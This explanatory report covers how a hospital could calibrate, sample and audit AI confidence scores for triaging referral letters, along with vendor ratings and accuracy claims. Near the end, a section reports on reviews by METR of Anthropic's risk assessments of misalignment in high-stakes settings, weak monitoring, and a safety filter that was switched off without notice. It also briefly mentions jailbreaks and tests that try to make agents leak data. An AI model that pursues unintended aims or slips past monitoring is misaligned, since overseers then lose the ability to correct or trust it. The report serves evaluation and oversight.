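The method works because the new letter is just one more letter of the same kind. Once a specialist has labelled it, it will have a result of its own, and that result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the other 99. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in those cases the set contains the right label. The general guarantee, for results without ties, is

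1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This holds no matter how bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets. Mariya's sets met their target to within 0.6 percentage points in all 24 of her settings. At a 10% error rate, though, the sets for Jais on Arabic questions contained 89% of the options on average, compared with the 90% that choosing options at random would have required, and two-thirds of the sets contained every option.

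The 90% is an average over all the batches of 99 letters that the hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. The true coverage for a given batch has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so 87% would not be unusual. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also averages over the new letters. The 71-year-old woman's letter had a probability of 0.91 for routine, so the set would contain only "routine". That error is one of the 10% that the guarantee allows. If one letter in ten is urgent, the sets could leave out "urgent" for every urgent letter and still be right 90% of the time. The clinic can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each label from past letters with that label, if it has enough urgent ones. It can't get the same guarantee for each individual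 letter without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs of this.

### When the cases change

Conformal prediction and temperature scaling both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the distribution changes, which statisticians call distribution shift, the scores can become inaccurate even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right label for 95% of typed letters and 45% of handwritten ones. If one letter in ten is handwritten, overall coverage is 90%. If a large practice joins the scheme and half of the letters are now handwritten, coverage drops to 70%.

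If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration letters that resemble the new ones. This restores the guarantee as long as the relation between letters and correct labels has not changed. For gradual changes that nobody has measured, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend giving recent cases more weight. In their example of predicting temperatures from weather data, the software keeps recalculating the threshold from a window of recent cases.

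The hospital may wait months to learn that a patient was urgent, whereas a weather forecaster soon learns the true temperature. If nobody rereads the patient's letter, the hospital may never find out.

### How clinical laboratories check their instruments

Medical laboratories have a similar problem with blood analysers, whose readings can drift while still looking normal, so they test samples of known value, called controls. US federal rules require a laboratory to run controls every day it tests patients' samples (Wadsworth Center, 2021). A test that measures a quantity needs two controls of different concentrations, since an analyser may be accurate at normal levels and wrong at high ones. A test that gives a yes or no needs a positive and a negative control. For tests on the group of bacteria that includes the cause of tuberculosis, federal regulations require one organism known to react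 and one known not to (eCFR, *Mycobacteriology*).

Some tests need more frequent checks. For blood clotting tests, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required two levels of control every eight hours and whenever the laboratory changed a reagent. When a test fails, inspectors ask whether the laboratory has reviewed every patient's result since the last acceptable control. The daily checks limit how many patients a hidden fault can affect.

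Doing the minimum number of checks doesn't guarantee accuracy. Westgard (2003), writing for laboratory staff, called two controls every 24 hours "an easy way out" of deciding how much checking a particular method needs.

Daily controls are also first-party evidence, because the laboratory checks its own work. US laboratories must therefore enrol in outside proficiency testing for many tests. An approved programme sends them samples without the answers, typically five at a time, three times a year. Staff must treat these like patients' samples and may not compare results with another laboratory before the deadline for reporting them. The pass mark is 80% for most tests and 100% for blood groups. A laboratory that fails the same test in two rounds in a row, or in two out of three, may have to retrain its staff, stop offering the test or lose payments from Medicare, the public insurer. A laboratory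 that deliberately sends the samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate.

A test of five samples can reveal only large faults. If passing requires at least four correct results, a laboratory that gets each sample right 80% of the time would pass about 74% of the time.

### Control letters for an AI system

The hospital could build its own controls from letters on which several specialists have agreed, as Roberts's four rheumatologists did. Each morning, staff would run a few through the whole system, including the scanner. They would choose letters from every category, some typed and some handwritten. They would repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model or its instructions, as a laboratory does with a new reagent. If a control failed, they would reread the letters the system had marked since the last good result.

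Laboratories that use calibration material as a control must take it from a different batch than the one they used to calibrate the instrument. Likewise, the letters used to set the temperature or the conformal threshold can't also serve as the test. The control letters must also be kept secret, because a vendor could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then pass without being any better at reading new ones. ConfidenceBench keeps its questions private for this reason, but it has no pass mark or sanctions, and it tests models without a hospital's scanner and instructions.

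Controls are weaker evidence for language models than for analysers. If an analyser is right at a low and a high concentration, it is probably right in between. Letters have no such scale, so a model that handles twenty correctly may fail on the next because of an odd phrase. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required laboratories without suitable control materials to find another way of detecting errors. The hospital's equivalent would be to have specialists reread a random sample of current letters, including ones marked routine with high confidence. The sample would reflect the present mix of letters, so the hospital could measure calibration and notice a shift.

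Testing for rare errors takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the system marks at most one in a hundred urgent letters as routine, the specialists would have to check about 300 urgent letters and find no such error. If one letter in ten is urgent, they would have to reread about 3,000 letters to find that many urgent ones.

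## How people and workflows act on confidence scores

Once the hospital knows how reliable its scores are, it has to decide which labels its clerks can act on without a specialist reading the letter first. The usual approach is to set a threshold and send every letter that scores below it to a specialist. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be and how much work a check takes.

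### The review rule

Let p be the probability that a label is right, L the cost of a wrong label and c the cost of having a specialist read the letter. Accepting the label has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Review costs c, assuming for now that the specialist is always right. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose we assign a loss of 500 units to an error, including the harm to the patient, and a loss of 5 units to a review. The threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 0.99, so a specialist should read every letter that scores below 0.99. The 71-year-old woman's letter scored 0.91, so accepting the label had an expected loss of 0.09 × 500, or 45 units, nine times the loss from a review.

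The rule goes back to Chow (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it doesn't require an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, the hospital accepts the label whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. It only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, but getting that wrong can be expensive. If labels scored at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, each one the hospital accepts costs 50 units on average, not 5. Accepting 1,000 of them would cost about 50,000 units, while having specialists read all 1,000 letters would cost 5,000.

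The figure of 500 is for an urgent letter marked routine. If the figure for the opposite error is only 20 units, because it wastes an early appointment, the threshold for letters marked urgent is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Using one threshold for all labels would send specialists too many letters marked urgent or too few marked routine.

Specialists also make mistakes. Lonkar (2026) accounts for this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* by including r, the error rate after review. The condition becomes p < 1 − r − c/L. With r at 2%, the hospital's threshold for routine labels falls from 0.99 to 0.97, and a review costs 15 units, 5 for the specialist's time and 10 for the remaining errors.

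The rule may also send specialists more letters than they have time to read. Lonkar treats review capacity as a separate limit. If no threshold keeps both the error rate and the workload within their limits, the system isn't fit to run automatically, and the hospital shouldn't loosen the error limit after seeing the test results.

A hospital that used the system anyway would have to choose which letters to check first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared ways of making that choice on 720 answers, half of them wrong, when reviewers could check only 144. Even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by the estimated risk of error left 60.5%. A second ranking, which also considered how serious each error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it, left 60%. Reviewers using it would have seen about 102 errors with a clear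 correction, compared with 43 under the first ranking. But more of the serious errors went unreviewed, because many of them were hard to correct. The second ranking would therefore suit a clinic poorly, since a specialist there can prevent most of the harm just by noticing that a patient needs an early appointment.

### The risk-coverage curve

Accepting only the outputs with high scores is called selective prediction. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines its two main measures. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 letters a week and the system mislabels 100 of them:

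| Threshold | Letters accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 700 | 70% | 20 | 2.9% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 40% | 4 | 1% |

Vendors sometimes quote selective risk (the error rate on the cases a system handles itself) without coverage (the share of cases it handles). For example, a vendor could call a system "99% accurate" when it passes 60% of its work to specialists and the figure applies only to the other 40%.

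*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that connects the error rate among accepted outputs to the errors that reviewers see:

selective risk = e × (1 − k)/(1 − b)

Here e is the overall error rate, b is the share of outputs that people review and k is the share of all errors that fall in that reviewed part. At a threshold of 0.99, the error rate among the accepted letters is 0.10 × 0.04/0.40, or 1%. If the scores had no relation to correctness, specialists who reviewed 60% of the letters would cover only 60% of the errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be 10%.

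How far the curve falls therefore depends on discrimination, even when calibration is good. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%. The share withheld fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

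A system can also have a low selective risk overall but a high error rate in the cases that matter most. *DelistBench* (2026) tested how well models with web search could complete a database of corporate events. With Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores, the system could automatically accept 73% of records, with an error rate of 3.7% among them. But most of the accepted records had no event to find. Across the models tested, the system accepted at most 19% of the records that did contain an event, and between 44% and 71% of those accepted were wrong. The hospital should therefore draw a separate curve for urgent letters.

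### Sampling the confident outputs

With a threshold of 0.99, four wrong labels a week go straight to the booking clerks, and nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the other 396. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the same problem in an audit of a widely used model that runs on people's own devices. The model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers, and only agreement between repeated answers helped to tell them apart.

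The random sample of letters that specialists reread therefore has to include some of these 400. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a model to assign codes to descriptions of workplace injuries, and accepts a code if the model's confidence is above a set threshold. The model assigned 26% of occupation codes for 2014 and an estimated 91% for 2018. In a presentation on the project, the Bureau advised others to move slowly, hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing.

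A small sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose specialists reread 20 of the 400 accepted letters each week, at a cost of 100 units. If the labels are 99% accurate, the sample has only about a 2% chance of containing two or more errors. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the chance is 61%, and the hospital would probably find out within two weeks. Without the sample, it would keep losing 20,000 units a week, ten times what it expected. A fall from 99% to 98% would take much longer to detect.

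### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that a score can safely direct human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the MASAI trial in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to the standard procedure. For the other half, the AI system Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas.

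A planned safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 83,231. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, or 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 women. The difference in detection rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
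|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The safety analysis couldn't show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed. For that, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is none. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for all 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval: 0.65 to 1.18). The AI procedure passed because the upper limit was below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, but the trial did not establish that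 the procedure reduces interval cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

This is good evidence for using a score to decide between one reader and two, but not for letting a score replace the only reader, because a radiologist read every examination. Radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, but they knew that the scores were low, which may have made them less likely to find more. The low count therefore isn't enough to justify skipping those examinations. The trial took place at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, and it tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much the scores contributed by themselves.

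The closest equivalent for the hospital would be for one clinician to read every referral letter and a second to read those most likely to be urgent. The hospital would also need its own version of the interval-cancer count, such as the number of patients marked routine who later arrived as emergencies.

### What people infer from an AI's answer

A software threshold applies the same way to every letter, but a person who sees an answer also judges how reliable it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how accurate these judgments are. They showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The participants could not see the models' token probabilities.

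On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. When people read the models' normal explanations, they were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

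People were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A warning is useful only if the recipient can do better than the model. A booking clerk who sees "routine, 55%" can't work out which category is right, so the software should send the letter to a specialist.

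### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output uncritically, and it can affect even specialists who know enough to correct an AI system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from lacking good advice on the three cases rather than from following bad advice.

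In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The citations acted as an informal, partly valid confidence signal. When most of the doctors who rated a question thought that at least one source supported the system's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when the system was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the system's answer, and in only 8 of 23 where they did. These samples are small, and the doctors judged the support themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive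 because the answer had already persuaded them.

Two pathology studies found very different rates of harm from AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in an image were tumour cells. AI advice led them to change a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and a wrong one to a right one in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI advice in 0.6% of 5,264 observations. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted the error and did worse as a result. The low overall rate is therefore mostly due to the AI's accuracy, and is weak evidence of how well pathologists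 resist wrong advice.

Displaying confidence can help doctors decide when to be sceptical. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 doctors trained in using AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was averaged across three language models from different families, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The average gain also doesn't rule out harm when the light is green and the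 advice is wrong, which is the situation where the results from Chanda and colleagues are most worrying.

Automation bias also reduces the value of the hospital's reviews. Suppose specialists who can see the label "routine, 91%" miss half of the wrong labels. Reviewing a letter with that label then has an expected cost of 5 + 0.045 × 500, or 27.5 units. This is still less than the 45 units for accepting the label, but far more than the 5 units used in the simple rule. Lonkar recommends measuring how often reviewers accept machine errors and how often they change correct outputs. The hospital could do this by adding letters with known wrong labels to the review queue. It could also hide the label until the specialist has chosen a category, and send any disagreement to a second specialist. Letting the first specialist settle it would be riskier, because doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study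 also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and some still gave up a correct one.

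## Ratings, certificates and accuracy claims for AI vendors

A hospital can use planted errors and blind rereading to test a system it already runs. When it is still choosing a supplier, it has to rely mostly on ratings, certificates and the vendors' own figures. These are based on different evidence, so a good result means something different in each case.

| Kind | Evidence | Scoring | What a good result means |
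|---|---|---|---|
| Expert index | Mostly public documents | Experts' grades, averaged | Experts approve of the practices the company has documented |
| Transparency index | What the company has published | Points for each item disclosed | The company discloses a lot |
| Benchmark grade | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Share of correct or safe answers | The model did well on those questions |
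| Leaderboard | Votes or benchmark results | Rank | The model beat the others on the list |
| Compliance certificate | Policies, records and interviews | An auditor's opinion | The company had the required controls |
| Vendor's accuracy figure | Tests the vendor chose | The vendor's own definition of an error | It depends on the definition and the cases |

Only the vendor's figure is likely to concern the task the hospital has in mind, and it is first-party evidence.

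### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies added to it by answering a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the domains they knew well. The institute converted these grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

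| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Letter grades can make small differences look important. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, but its fall to a C is weak evidence that its practices got worse. The institute has also added two indicators since then, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer has joined the panel.

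Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose two reviewers agree that a company deserves an A (4.0) for its internal testing and a D (1.0) for its use of outside testers. One gives internal testing twice the weight and gets 3.0, a B. The other does the reverse and gets 2.0, a C. The published average would be 2.5, a C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers couldn't tell that the reviewers differed only in how they weighted the two indicators.

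Averaging grades across domains also loses information. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. A buyer who cares about one domain should look up that grade and the evidence behind it, which the institute publishes in an appendix.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more to credit, and taking part was one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. Most of the index's evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the institute can't verify their claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

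The choice of reviewers and indicators also affects the ratings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can therefore lose credit for disagreeing about policy. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models openly and leave customers to add their own controls. That is a fair objection to judging an open model by how it behaves without those controls, but it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the full safety framework that the institute urged it to publish.

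None of the 37 indicators measures how well a model sorts referral letters. The closest are general safety benchmarks, one of which includes calibration. The index could still help the hospital judge whether a developer takes safety seriously.

### Transparency indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The biggest gaps were in training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release.

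Changes to the index may explain some of the fall. The 2025 edition added new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the last two averages are not directly comparable.

A high score means that the developer has disclosed more information, which may be unfavorable. A developer that publishes a poor test result can earn the same credit as one that publishes a good result. Disclosure is useful to the hospital if it answers a specific question, such as whether anyone has tested the model on handwritten text.

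### Benchmark grades and leaderboards

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades models by how often they give unsafe answers to a set of risky prompts. A grade of "Good" means the model gave roughly as many unsafe answers as a reference system. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A buyer whose system will receive text from strangers should therefore ask for the jailbreak result.

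Leaderboards rank models. On Arena, one of the most popular, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Future of Life Institute used Arena's rankings to help decide which companies to grade. But the votes measure what people prefer rather than whether the answers are accurate. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made participants more confident, so a model might climb the rankings just by writing more.

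Developers can also improve their rank by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. A developer who published only that score would appear to have made progress. Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper. However, the Llama 4 entry that ranked near the top in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly released model ranked far lower. The hospital should check that any rating applies to the exact version it would receive.

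Even an honest benchmark score depends on what counts as success. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question several times. The five best models got very different scores under three rules:

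| Rule | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One right answer in four tries is enough | 100% |
| One try | 96% to 98% |
| Right every time, on all variants | 80.5% to 92.4% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between results under the most lenient and strictest rules ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A vendor could truthfully quote any of the three figures.

The hospital's system reads each letter once, so the single-try figure is the right one for estimating how many labels will be wrong. The strictest rule matters when staff assume that a system that got one letter right will get a similar one right. It matters even more for agents, because an agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step task without an error only 54% of the time, if its errors are independent.

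Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in trials, so the scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary work. Their breakdown of the errors is more useful to the hospital, because a system that reads scanned letters as images may share the models' weakness in visual perception. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

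### Compliance certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibility to named people, assess risks and effects on the public, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. For certification, an outside auditor inspects documents and interviews staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. In a survey reported by Stanford HAI, 36% of respondents said the standard had influenced their practices, though this does not mean they were certified.

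The standard sets no minimum accuracy. A vendor could measure an error rate of 10% on urgent letters, record it, decide that the risk is acceptable and still comply. The certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover one office or product and exclude the product the hospital is buying.

SOC 2, which comes from the American accountancy profession, is strictly a report and not a certificate. In it, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over its customers' data. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

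A clean Type 2 report on the hospital's vendor may be good evidence that only authorised engineers changed the model last year, but it doesn't show whether one of those changes made the model worse at recognising giant cell arteritis. The processing integrity category comes closest, since it covers whether processing is complete and accurate. But the accountant judges the company against objectives the company wrote, and many reports leave the category out.

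Newer schemes add tests of what the AI does. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents published in 2025, requires technical testing at least every three months, including attempts to make an agent leak data or produce harmful output. These tests are better evidence of behaviour than written policies, and repeating them helps with products that change often. But they cover general failures, so the hospital would still have to check how the product handles rheumatology letters. Under all three schemes, companies normally choose and pay their own auditors.

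### From a rating to one letter

Suppose the hospital finds a supplier whose system really is 98% accurate on the hospital's letters. Over 50,000 letters, the hospital should expect 1,000 wrong labels, and the rating doesn't show which ones they are. Based on that figure alone, the label on the letter about the woman with blurred vision has the same 2% chance of being wrong as the label on a letter about a sore thumb.

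As with the prediction sets, a good average can hide errors in one category. If 5,000 of the letters are urgent, the system could mark 1,000 of them routine, missing one urgent patient in five, and still be 98% accurate.

### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Both limits equal 1 per 100,000, so the claims differ only if "critical" and "severe" mean different things.

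In 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four Texas hospitals had the software, as the law firm Manatt notes in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces signed a five-year agreement but told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed its rate was accurate. The agreement therefore didn't establish the true rate, and Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces paid no financial settlement.

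An error rate this low would be expensive to verify. The hospital needed about 300 error-free urgent letters to support a limit of 1 in 100, so supporting the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. The checkers would also need the patients' records, because a fluent summary can contain an invented diagnosis. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by then, and about 54 of them would contain a severe error at the advertised limit.

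The agreement mainly required disclosure. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, explains in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* that Pieces must state clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. A definition would at least let a hospital repeat the measurement on its own records. The hospital with the rheumatology clinic could likewise ask any vendor what counts as an error, what total the error rate is calculated from, who decided which outputs were wrong, and how many outputs they checked.

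### Epic's sepsis model

A model can perform worse on a hospital's records than its vendor claims. Epic, a large American supplier of patient record software, sold a conventional statistical model, rather than a language model, that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

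At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with it.

Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model before they use it. Epic had also defined sepsis by billing codes when it developed the model, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of sepsis and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current product.

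Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how timing can inflate such scores. In earlier records from the same hospital, the original model had an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act, the model did about as well as guessing. Some of its apparent skill had probably come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered.

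The same mistake could inflate a referral system's score. If the vendor tests the system on old letters that a nurse has already stamped "see this week", it can score well by reading the stamp. The hospital should test it on letters as they arrive.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some vendors rate the danger of their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's models. Its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, rose from "very low" to "low", according to the review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

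Anthropic downgraded one of its February verdicts. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, which Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. The February verdict had depended on this safeguard, and outsiders who read the February report had no way to know it was partly missing.

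METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has checked several of Anthropic's ratings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one of them in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had rated it, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities may no longer hold for the next model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

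Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version could have trusted the monitoring too much.

The reviewers had limited evidence because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

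METR had much wider access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026), published in May, had found that the matching section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

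Wider access made the evidence harder for outsiders to check. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

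In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

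## How paid ratings and audits go wrong, and what has corrected them

Vendors normally choose and pay the auditors who issue their SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which gives those auditors a financial reason to be lenient. Most buyers see only the result, so they can't tell a lenient audit from a strict one. The failure that would expose a lenient audit may come years later or never.

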